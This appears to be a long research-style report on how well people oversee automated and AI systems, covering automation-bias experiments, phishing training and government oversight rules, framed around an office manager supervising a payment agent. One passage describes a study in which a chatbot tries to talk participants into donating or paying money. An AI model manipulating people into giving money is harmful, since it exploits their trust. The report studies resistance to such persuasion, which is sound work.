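Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, asked 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system normally kept the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within set limits, but now and then a valve leaked or a sensor broke. When this happened, an automated aid was supposed to raise an alarm, diagnose the fault and show steps for fixing it.

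Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings. Each reading disappeared after ten seconds, so checking took some effort. They also had to write down one reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared, which gave them a reason to leave the monitoring to the aid.

On the first day, all the students practised finding and fixing faults by hand. On the second day, they practised with the aid, and the researchers warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the rest, it raised no alarm for two of the ten. These students recorded every fault and received feedback after each practice run, so that they knew about the missed alarms.

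The test followed immediately and included 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid raised no alarm for the 10th and 13th faults, misdiagnosed the 14th, and handled the rest correctly.

| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid showed no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who missed fault 10 (no alarm) | 80% | 18.2% |
| Students who missed fault 13 (no alarm) | 22.2% | 18.2% |

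The practice sharply cut these omission errors at fault 10. The sample was small (18.2% is two students out of 11), but a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

By fault 13, the students who had received only the warning were doing almost as well. They too had now experienced a missed alarm, and had presumably realised the alarm had failed when the readings went far out of range. The office manager may never learn this way, because the firm could overpay suppliers for months without anything looking wrong on her screen.

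### Why practice with one failure may not carry over

When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, about 74% of the students followed it (a commission error), and practice with missed alarms made almost no difference to that proportion. On the first nine faults, students had checked an average of only 60% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnosis, and the practice hadn't changed that either.

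The aid had sometimes failed to raise an alarm in training, but every diagnosis it gave had been right, so students had good reason to check for faults when no alarm sounded and no particular reason to doubt a diagnosis. The two kinds of checking also happen at different moments. To find a missed fault, a person has to keep watching while everything seems fine, whereas verifying a diagnosis means comparing a specific claim with the evidence.

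Bahner and colleagues describe the reverse pattern in a companion experiment, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. The second result is less secure because it came from an exploratory analysis. There is also some evidence against it from a 1996 study by Muir and Moray, in which distrust of one function did spread to others.

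Suppose that during the office manager's training the agent fails to flag an invoice that appears twice. She may develop the useful habit of opening the invoice list even in weeks without flags. But when the agent recommends merging two supplier records, she could still approve without comparing the addresses. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every automated function. That is easy for an aid with two functions, but an AI agent that reads emails, matches invoices and rewrites its own program can fail in far more ways, so a trainer would have to pick the most serious ones.

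Two years later, *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) tested practice with wrong diagnoses on 88 engineering students. The researchers warned all the students to cross-check every diagnosis. Half then received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and everyone received one at the end. Two of the 44 students with the earlier experience (4.5%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4%). The practice and the test involved the same kind of failure, and the 2008 results suggest that practice should work in that case.

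Students who had seen a longer run of correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow a wrong one, although the researchers had expected them to be. Five of the 44 who had just seen 20 correct diagnoses followed the wrong one, compared with six of the 44 who had seen only five. But the longest sessions lasted two hours, so this is weak evidence about how staff would check a weekly payment file that has been correct for a year.

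Looking at the evidence wasn't always enough either. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it, and four of those five did not seem to have properly taken in what they saw. An office manager could open the supplier's statement every week, as she was trained to, and still not notice that its total differs from the payment.

Even without any experience of a failure, about 20% of the students in 2010 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 74% in 2008. The comparison is rough because the researchers changed the simulation between the two experiments. But in 2010 they also admitted only students who had passed a test of finding faults by hand. Skill at that task may therefore have mattered at least as much as practice with failures.

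Every student in these experiments had learned to find faults without the aid, but the office manager has not been trained to do this with programs. Practice could get her to compare payments with statements more often, but it wouldn't enable her to check the program itself.

### How far the review and the experiments conflict

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote with Raja Parasuraman, seems to contradict all this. It concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency.

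Much of the conflict between the review and the Berlin results disappears if "prevent" in the review means "eliminate", since some of the Berlin students still made errors after practising with failures. The results on warnings also fit the review, because 80% of the students who had received only a warning missed the fault that triggered no alarm. "Simple practice" may just mean using a machine that works, which gives people no experience of it failing.

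Two experiments provide good evidence that some training can reduce automation bias for a while, so the review would mislead anyone who took it to mean that training makes no difference. Omission errors fell from 80% to 18% in one experiment, and commission errors fell from 20% to 5% in the other. The researchers tested students in a simulator on the same day as the training, so nobody should expect drops that large in an office.

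More recent experiments suggest that warnings can help a little too. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples. The disease was present if, for example, dark cells outnumbered light ones. An AI system helped them but repeatedly made the same kind of mistake.

In the first experiment, with 175 university students, the researchers told some that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told others that it was right 80% of the time, and gave the rest no figure. Students told the error rate followed fewer wrong suggestions than those told the accuracy rate, although the two figures mean the same thing. They were also less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later worked alone. In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and bias made students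 less likely to repeat the mistakes later.

In the third experiment, however, people with AI help made more errors than people working unaided, even though the warning gave some protection. Anyone with decent eyesight could have classified these samples correctly, so the warning only had to make people look. But an office manager who reads that her agent is wrong 20% of the time still doesn't know which payments to doubt.

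### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

A longer course doesn't fully protect people either, even when they know the subject well. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

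Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) along with their usual references. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which version the participants had received.

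| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice diagnosis accuracy | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower (10.0 to 26.6) |

The loss on the three flawed cases was probably larger than 14 points. If the planted errors had no effect on the three sound cases, the loss on the flawed ones would have averaged about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

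Automation bias may explain only part of the gap. A physician who spotted and ignored all three planted errors would still have lacked the correct advice that the other group received on those cases. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of missing good advice.

The trial also had no untrained group, because its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, required every physician to complete the training before taking part. The results therefore show that trained physicians remain vulnerable. They don't show whether the training helped, since untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or far more.

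In a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way of prompting physicians to look harder at doubtful advice. Seventy-two physicians with AI training again worked through six cases with planted errors in three, this time with ChatGPT-5.1. Half saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

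The ratings came from three other AI models, so the physicians received something close to a second opinion. The improvement therefore doesn't show that simply reminding them to be careful would work. It also depends on the other models recognising the mistake. If those models made the same mistake, a favourable rating could make people trust bad advice more. Errors that researchers plant may be easier for a model to recognise than the ones ChatGPT makes by itself.

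As subject specialists, the physicians could compare a suspicious recommendation with what they knew about the disease. A non-specialist would know less about the subject and so would probably catch fewer errors. But the physicians had to solve each case themselves, whereas if the office manager saw a red light next to a payment, she could hold the payment and ask someone, which requires no knowledge of programming.

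### Teachers who could see the right answer

Overseers can let errors through even when they know the subject and can see the evidence. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and asked what grade it deserved. A list beside the exercise marked each of its five answers correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made 8 the fair grade, and the others saw one, which made it 2.

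The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had suggested the grade and told the rest that an AI system had. Both groups saw the same suggested grade, so any difference between them came from who they were told had suggested it.

| Suggested grade of 5 | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (8 was fair) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
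| Too lenient (2 was fair) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjusting for differences between teachers, the AI label added an estimated 0.30 points to the error when the grade was too harsh (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), an increase of 22%. There was no clear effect when the grade was too lenient, but that estimate was imprecise, and an effect of about the same size is still possible.

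The label mattered less than the suggestion itself. The suggested grade was three points off the fair grade, and teachers who thought it came from a colleague still ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points off. Some may have had other reasons for their grades, such as not wanting to give a child 2 out of 10. But they could have found the fair grade by counting the correct answers, so a lack of knowledge can't explain much of the gap.

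The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was strongest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they are a reason not to assume that staff who are confident with technology will supervise it best.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI grade because they took harshness as a sign of competence. This explanation is shaky because the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had chosen a grade, and the teachers rated the AI as less competent than a colleague in both scenarios.

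The experiment didn't test any training. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reported in August 2026 that the researchers were developing a course for teachers on overseeing AI. Megalokonomou said it was "not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong", and that they needed to see how and when their own judgement was likely to fail. The Berlin experiments support that idea, but the course still needs to be tested.

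### Teaching people how AI works

Some courses explain how AI systems work, in the hope that people will then judge the output better. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutorial in which the learner acts as a language model in training and has to predict the next word, imitate example answers and then choose the answers that score best. About half of the 274 US adults in the study took the tutorial, and the others watched a video on the history of AI.

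Everyone then dealt with a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or steered them towards a featured hotel. The tutorial cut the odds of the chatbot succeeding by 42%. For example, if 50 out of 100 people had given in after the video, about 37 would have done so after the tutorial. The confidence interval runs from a 4% reduction to a 65% reduction, so the true effect could be very small.

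Resisting persuasion is different from finding errors. The tutorial also made people less likely to donate to charity, even though donating isn't a mistake, so some of them may just have become warier of the chatbot. Among those who paid, people who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity ($71.81 on average against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). This is weak evidence of better judgement, because the averages leave out everyone who refused.

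### Phishing exercises at work

Unlike any of those experiments, phishing exercises require people to report a problem, and they involve ordinary staff at work. A phishing email tries to trick someone into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many organisations send their employees harmless imitations and direct anyone who falls for one to a training page.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied the use of imitation phishing emails for 15 months at a large company that works in logistics, finance, transport and IT. The 14,773 participants included office staff, field workers and branch staff who served the public. The emails arrived among their normal messages, so participants were not expecting them as they might in a laboratory.

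The training page told employees that they had failed an exercise, pointed out the clues they should have noticed and offered tips, a video and quizzes. Reading it was voluntary. The page made employees more likely to fall for later phishing emails. The researchers suggest one reason is that it gave people a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them.

Earlier studies had found that such training worked, but they were smaller or shorter, or used role-play. The company had been running phishing exercises with training before the study was planned, so many of the employees who didn't see the page during the experiment may have seen something similar earlier. This makes the study better evidence on whether more training of this kind helps than on whether any training does.

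*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain and Jost, 2024), a later study also from ETH Zurich, was more favourable to the exercises. It found that they worked as a periodic reminder that phishing exists. But employees rarely read the training material, because they lacked time or didn't think it would be useful. Making it compulsory didn't help even the most susceptible employees, whose problem was inattention rather than lack of knowledge.

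These results seem to conflict with those from Berlin, where experiencing a failure made the difference. The page told employees about a mistake they had just made, and many of them made another one anyway. Timing could explain this, because the Berlin students took their test within a couple of hours of practising, whereas an employee might not get another phishing email for weeks. The students were also there to practise, while the employees were trying to do their jobs and could close the page. A firm that trains its office manager once a year would probably get results closer to those for phishing.

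A short notice that an email looked suspicious did make employees less likely to fall for it, but listing the reasons for suspicion brought no significant further benefit. In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, reviewers did better the more information the screen showed them. The results may differ because the notice already marked the suspicious email, while those reviewers had to work out for themselves which requests were unsafe.

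The most encouraging results came from a button the company gave participants for reporting suspicious emails. They reported thousands, which helped uncover hundreds of real phishing campaigns that the company hadn't seen before. Reports of the imitation emails came in quickly enough that the company could have detected a new campaign within minutes. Employees kept reporting throughout the study, and the company could handle the workload with some automatic sorting.

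This worked because many people received the same or similar emails. Suppose each recipient has only a 5% chance of reporting a phishing email, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ recipients reports it is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

If each recipient of a phishing email independently had a 5% chance of reporting it, a company with 100 recipients would almost certainly get at least one report (99.4%). With five recipients, the chance would be 23%. If the office manager is the only person who sees a payment file, the chance that an error in it gets reported would be 5% at the same rate. A reporting rate that protects a large company from phishing could therefore leave a small firm with almost no protection from a faulty agent. Showing the file to several people would help, but only if they don't all assume that someone else is checking it.

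Phishing is also easier to notice and report than faults in delegated work. A phishing email often contains visible clues, such as a sender's name that doesn't match the address, while the credit-note fault leaves nothing odd on the payment list. Reporting an email takes one click and doesn't criticise a colleague or hold up anyone's work. To report the credit-note fault, the office manager might have to delay every supplier's payment because of a suspicion she can't prove.

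The resemblance is closest for routine work. The employees most likely to fall for phishing used a computer every day for repetitive tasks in one specialised program. They were more vulnerable than people whose jobs didn't require a computer, though the study doesn't establish why. Someone who approves a similar payment file every Friday does much the same kind of work.

### Comparing the training methods

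The best method depends on why the overseer is missing errors. For the office manager, the evidence suggests something like this:

| Method | Could help if | Unlikely to help if |
|---|---|---|
| Information that the agent can fail | She assumes its work is always right | She knows it can fail but not what to check |
| Practice with planted errors | She can do the check but often skips it | The real fault is of a kind she hasn't practised |
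| Feedback on her own results | She wrongly thinks her checks are thorough | Nobody knows which of her decisions were right |
| A prompt when she has to decide | Software or a colleague can identify doubtful payments | Nothing else would recognise the fault either |

Giving people information is the cheapest of these methods but has the weakest effect. Practice with planted errors has the strongest results, though they come from small experiments on engineering students. The effect of feedback alone is hard to determine. The Berlin students received feedback as part of their practice, and participants in the coding experiment improved after seeing their results, but neither study compared groups that differed only in whether they received feedback. The survey of US contract overseers doesn't help here because it linked training topics to contract results and didn't compare teaching methods.

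Prompts have the best evidence from real work, which comes from the phishing study, and they don't rely on anyone remembering a course. But someone has to build a system that detects when to show them, and if a rule is as clear as "deduct every credit note", software could block any payment that breaks it.

A small firm could combine practice, feedback and a regular reminder without buying anything. Once a month, the director could take a copy of the payment file and leave out a credit note, repeat an invoice or change a supplier's bank details. The office manager would check it as usual, and the director would tell her the result that afternoon, before anyone paid anything. The errors should vary because practice with one kind may not help with another. She should know that the firm runs these tests, since secret ones could make her feel that the director is trying to catch her out. The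 director should also record any false alarms.

Measuring her detection rate this way would take a long time. If she found nine of the 12 planted errors in a year, her true rate for errors like these could plausibly be from 47% to 91%. The exercise would still be a useful reminder, and a single missed error could show the director that she needs a supplier's statement or an explanation of how credit notes work.

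It could also test whether she tells anyone, which the laboratory experiments left out. If the director asked a colleague to plant an error without telling him which week, he could find out whether her warning reached him, how long it took, and whether he acted on it.

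## Rules on appointing, certifying and instructing overseers

Government rules on oversight require an organisation to put someone in charge and train them, and for US federal contracts that person must also be certified. The rules mostly don't require anything like the director's monthly test. The contracting rules are older and more detailed than the rules for AI, but both do little to establish whether the overseer can recognise a fault.

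### The US appointment letter after the 2025 and 2026 reforms

US agencies now appoint contracting officer's representatives (CORs) under a shortened version of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The FAR Council began publishing the new text in 2025, and agencies adopted it through class deviations, which let them depart from the codified rules. The Department of Commerce (2025) postponed its start date from 15 December 2025 to 15 January 2026, about two weeks before the Defense Department's.

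The new text isn't permanent yet. Nearly all agencies have adopted the deviations, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. But by 18 September 2026 the Council had started only eight of the 12 formal rulemakings needed to rewrite the whole regulation, and had given no date for the final rules.

Under the revised section on CORs, as reproduced by the Department of Energy (2025), the appointment letter must do four things:

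- specify how far the COR may act for the contracting officer
- give the period the appointment covers
- state that the COR can't pass the authority on to anyone else
- state that the COR may be personally liable for unauthorised acts.

The contracting officer must also explain the COR's duties clearly in writing and send the contractor a copy of the appointment, which should help the contractor know whose instructions it can follow.

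The new text keeps most of the COR rules, according to a comparison with the old text by the law firm Crowell & Moring. It requires the COR to be "qualified by training and experience", where the old text required training and experience "commensurate with the responsibilities to be delegated". The new phrase no longer explicitly ties the COR's qualifications to the delegated responsibilities, though an agency could reasonably read it the same way. The new text also requires the letter to identify only the extent of the COR's authority, and drops the requirement to identify its limits.

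Contracting officers must assign a COR to every contract that isn't firm-fixed-price. Assigning one is optional on firm-fixed-price contracts, where the contractor gets a set price whatever the work costs. A fixed price protects the government from rising costs, but not from poor work like the unsafe guard towers in Afghanistan.

The Department of Defense is stricter. Its contracting officers must designate a COR within three business days of awarding any service contract, including fixed-price ones. The only exceptions are simple purchases made through simplified procedures, and the officer must record why each one doesn't need a COR. The department also bars contractors' employees from serving as CORs.

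### The surveillance plan and the COR's file

The appointment letter lists overseers' responsibilities, and the surveillance plan describes how they should check the work. According to the Department of Defense's *Contracting Officer's Representatives Guidebook* (2022), the plan must contain measurable criteria for inspecting and accepting the work, matched to the performance standards in the statement of work. Overseers might look for visible damage or missing parts, or watch a performance test. They can check everything, take a sample or run tests at intervals.

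A good plan could make up for some missing knowledge, because a specialist can write it for a non-specialist to follow. For the office manager, a programmer might write "each month, pick ten suppliers at random and compare the amount paid with the supplier's own statement", which she could do without knowing how the program works. However, the plan is limited by how well its writer anticipates what might go wrong.

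The guidebook also tells CORs never to accept an item if they are unsure about it. This helps non-specialists, who may otherwise think they need to prove a fault before delaying acceptance. If the work falls short, the COR must identify the deficiencies and advise the contracting officer, who can reject the work or take steps the COR can't take alone: withholding fees, issuing a stop-work order or ending the contract.

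CORs have to keep a file on each contract, and in the Department of Defense the contracting officer must now review it within six months of the award and then every year. Within 30 days of each review, the contracting officer has to give feedback to the COR's supervisor and discuss any inadequate performance with the COR. These reviews are a sensible response to overseers who stop inspecting unnoticed. But the contracting officer checks the file for accuracy and completeness, so a COR who inspected the welds but misjudged them could still have a complete file.

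The revised FAR section on CORs contains no specific duty to report suspected fraud, but CORs still have one under the general ethics rules for the executive branch, which require employees to disclose waste, fraud, abuse and corruption to the appropriate authorities. The guidebook also has a section on fraud indicators. Someone who reads only the appointment letter could easily miss the duty to report, so it would make sense for the letter to state it and name the office to contact.

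### Certification levels for US contract overseers

Civilian agencies use a three-level certificate called the FAC-COR, which dates in its present form from a 2011 memo. The table's requirements for getting the certificate come from the Federal Acquisition Institute's *FAC-COR Certification Requirements*, and those for keeping it come from a version the institute had online in 2020.

| Level | Suitable contracts | Initial training | Previous COR experience | Further training every two years |
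|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Simple and low-risk | 8 hours | None | 8 hours |
| II | Moderate to high complexity and risk | 40 hours | 1 year | 40 hours |
| III | The agency's most complex and critical | 60 hours | 2 years | 40 hours |

The training covers the role of the contracting officer's representative (COR) and the basic rules of contracting. The experience must be in COR-related work but can come from the private sector. Extensive experience or other training can replace a standard course if the person documents that they have met the course's objectives.

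None of this requires knowledge of the contractor's work. A COR could reach Level III by overseeing cleaning contracts for two years and would then hold the certification needed to oversee a software project. Agencies can add their own requirements, and the separate FAR requirement for suitable training and experience should rule out the worst mismatches. But a manager who sees "Level III" on a form may wrongly assume that it certifies knowledge of the work being overseen.

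The Defense Department classifies by contract instead. USAMRAA's *COR Information*, from an Army medical research contracting office, describes the three types:

- **Type A** covers fixed-price contracts with low performance risk and no incentive payments.
- **Type B** covers everything that isn't Type A or C.
- **Type C** covers contracts with unique requirements that call for higher education or specialised training.

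The department's standard for these types, DoD Instruction 5000.72, sets a minimum of six months' experience in the agency for Type A and 12 months for Types B and C. CORs must take refresher training every three years, at least eight hours for Type A and 16 for the others. The unit that needs the work decides what technical experience is relevant.

Type C is the closest either system comes to certifying subject knowledge, but someone has to recognise in advance that the contract needs it, which is a weak point when the unit writing the requirement has no specialists. The 2023 audit of information technology orders found unqualified CORs, which shows that nominations do go wrong.

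### The UK's contract management accreditation

The British government accredits contract managers at foundation, practitioner and expert level. The foundation level consists of online learning and a test on the basics of managing a contract. The higher levels are for people who manage more demanding contracts, and involve an assessment of their skills and experience against professional standards.

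Accreditation of this kind addresses some of what went wrong at the Ministry of Justice, where managers of several contracts didn't know what they were supposed to report. It could also have taught the tagging team to ask for independent data. It would have helped less with unclear escalation routes and inattentive senior managers, because those were faults in the organisation rather than in the contract managers.

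The number of people who have passed can't show whether the scheme works. An evaluation would need to compare similar contracts under accredited and unaccredited managers and have an independent way of finding the faults that both groups missed.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate requirements for the companies that build AI systems ("providers") and the organisations that use them ("deployers"). Three of its articles matter most for overseers.

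As originally adopted, Article 4 on AI literacy requires providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, given their background and how they will use the system. It has applied since February 2025 and covers ordinary office software as well as high-risk systems. It doesn't set a number of training hours or require a certificate.

Article 14 tells providers how to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to:

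- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the relevant public authority. It must also report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider.

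These rules are better for a non-specialist than the COR rules in two respects. They require that the system can be overseen, which could help with the first of the five steps, where a failure has to leave a visible trace. They also give the overseer authority, while a COR has to persuade a contracting officer. But the organisation has the duty to report, and Article 26 does not set out how a worried employee gets a warning to whoever makes that report.

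The requirement to stay aware of automation bias is also a weaker safeguard than it appears. Most of the Berlin students who had received only a warning still missed the first fault that the machine did not flag.

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to decide who gets public benefits. The office manager's payment agent probably wouldn't qualify, and Robodebt might not have either. The Act lists systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits as high-risk, but its definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that, like Robodebt's averaging, only follows rules written by people.

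The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the duties for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to start in August 2026, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The European Commission had also proposed replacing the duty in Article 4 with a duty on governments to encourage AI literacy, so organisations should check the amended wording before relying on the original.

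### US rules on federal AI use and purchase

The Office of Management and Budget, which sets management policy for US federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. Under the first, M-25-21, which covers agencies' own use of AI, each agency must appoint a chief AI officer and apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place.

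The minimum practices for high-impact systems include testing before use, continued monitoring, and human oversight with a fail-safe where practicable. People who operate a system must have enough training to interpret its output and manage its risks, and the agency decides how often to repeat the training. If a system doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency must stop using it unless the chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

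This gives the agency a strong reason to stop a system that lacks the required safeguards. The memorandum is less clear about what an individual operator should do after noticing a run of wrong outputs from a system that has all the safeguards, because it leaves internal reporting largely to the agency.

The second memorandum, M-25-22, tells agencies buying AI to write contracts that let them keep monitoring and testing a system after they buy it. An overseer with that right can ask for evidence other than the vendor's own reports. The Ministry of Justice lacked such evidence for its tagging contracts. Agencies must also consider whether to make contractors disclose AI they use to carry out other work. Australia's employment department could have used such a term with Deloitte, although the firm's own disclosure rule hadn't worked.

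Neither memorandum creates an AI equivalent of the COR's certificate. A COR who oversees an AI contract needs the same FAC-COR as one who oversees a cleaning contract of similar risk, plus anything else the agency requires.

### Australia's policy for AI in government

In September 2024, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency first required agencies to name accountable officials for AI. These officials are responsible for carrying out the policy across their agency, but don't necessarily check individual systems. A second version of the policy took effect in December 2025 and added an accountable owner for each AI use it covers. It also requires agencies to have a process for dealing with AI incidents and to train staff in responsible AI use, which the first version had only strongly recommended.

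Naming an owner for each use is an improvement for someone in the office manager's position, because a single official for a whole department is unlikely to know about her payment file. The incident process should give staff somewhere to take a concern. But Colleen Taylor also had places to take hers, including a help desk and the head of her department. A process run entirely inside an agency may fail in the same way if the agency's leaders are committed to the system.

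### The rules compared

| Rules | Named person | Required knowledge | Proof of competence | Power to stop the work | Route for reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US contract overseers | COR, appointed in writing | Contracting, plus suitable training and experience | Certificate, renewed regularly | Contracting officer only | COR to contracting officer |
| UK accreditation | Contract manager | Contract management | Test or assessment | Depends on the contract and department | Depends on the department |
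| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | People assigned by the deployer | Necessary competence and training | No set certificate | Overseer can stop the system, and deployer must suspend it if it poses a risk | Deployer to provider and public authority |
| US memoranda, high-impact AI | Chief AI officer for the agency | Enough to interpret the output and manage risks | Agency decides | Agency must stop non-compliant use unless waived | Mostly left to the agency |
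| Australian policy | Accountable official, and an owner for each covered use | Responsible use of AI | Completed staff training | Left to the agency | Agency's incident process |

The US contracting rules are the most specific about who the overseer is and whom they report to, while the EU rules are the most specific about stopping the system. None of the AI rules sets a standard proof of competence. This may not matter much, because the COR's certificate shows little about subject knowledge.

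### Whether a trained, named person catches failures

An organisation that follows any of these rules can still miss most failures. Some of the trained CORs in the 2016 audit of contracts in Afghanistan lacked the plans or the time to do their job. Deloitte had trained everyone on its Australian team to check AI output, and in the Pakistani trial, physicians with 20 hours of training still scored lower when ChatGPT's advice was wrong.

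The invented figures for 100 failures show how much rules about diligence could achieve. In that example, about 7 failures reached someone who could act. Suppose a new rule made the overseer look at all 60 failures that left a trace and report every one she recognised. If she still recognised only 40% of them, she would report 24. That is more than three times as many as before, a large gain from a letter and a clear reporting route, but 76 would still go unreported. To do better, the organisation would have to make more failures visible or give the job to someone who could recognise more of them.

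Certification might help overseers recognize failures, but none of the surveys, audits and experiments described so far measures its effect. The report on the 2003 survey gave no results for the question about certificates, and Ortega's study and the 2016 audit covered too few untrained CORs to compare with trained ones.

An agency could test fairly cheaply whether training for a new certificate helps overseers find faults. It usually can't train everyone at once, so it could choose at random who goes first. A few months later it could give the trained and untrained groups the same deliverables, some with planted faults, and count the faults found and the false alarms. Some of the faults should require subject knowledge to detect, because a course on contract rules might help overseers notice late deliveries but not bad welds.

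### Ben Green's objection to oversight policies

Some critics think rules like these can do harm. Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, made the best-known version of this argument in a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He reviewed 41 policies, some of which banned decisions made entirely by an algorithm, while some stressed that staff could overrule the algorithm and others required human involvement to be "meaningful".

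Green argued that the evidence doesn't support the assumption behind these policies. People are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and often override it when it is right. If so, a policy that requires oversight gives the public a false sense of security. It also makes a flawed system easier to adopt, because the agency can point to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, that person may get the blame instead of the vendor or the officials who chose the system.

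The manual step that the minister added to Robodebt in 2017 is an example of this, because the department could then say that a person was involved even though the averaging continued. A COR letter also has to warn overseers that they may be personally liable, but the federal rule doesn't require it to promise them time or an expert to consult.

Green would still allow people to take part in the process, but he proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case and approve or reject it before the agency goes ahead.

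A defender of the present rules could reply that duties and authority matter even when overseers are poor at detecting failures. The British contract managers had already noticed a problem with the tagging bills, so a named owner with a duty to report and the power to order an audit could have saved a lot of money without being any better at spotting errors. Customers, journalists and former employees also expose failures, and someone then needs the authority to halt the work.

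This reply seems right, but it doesn't answer Green's main point, which is about what organisations use the overseer to justify. A firm can sensibly put its office manager in charge of the payment file because somebody needs to be able to stop it, even if she catches only a few errors. But if the director removes the limit on what the agent can pay because she approves every file, he is relying on her detection rate and should know what it is. If she found four of 12 planted errors over a year, he could restore the limit and still let her stop payments.
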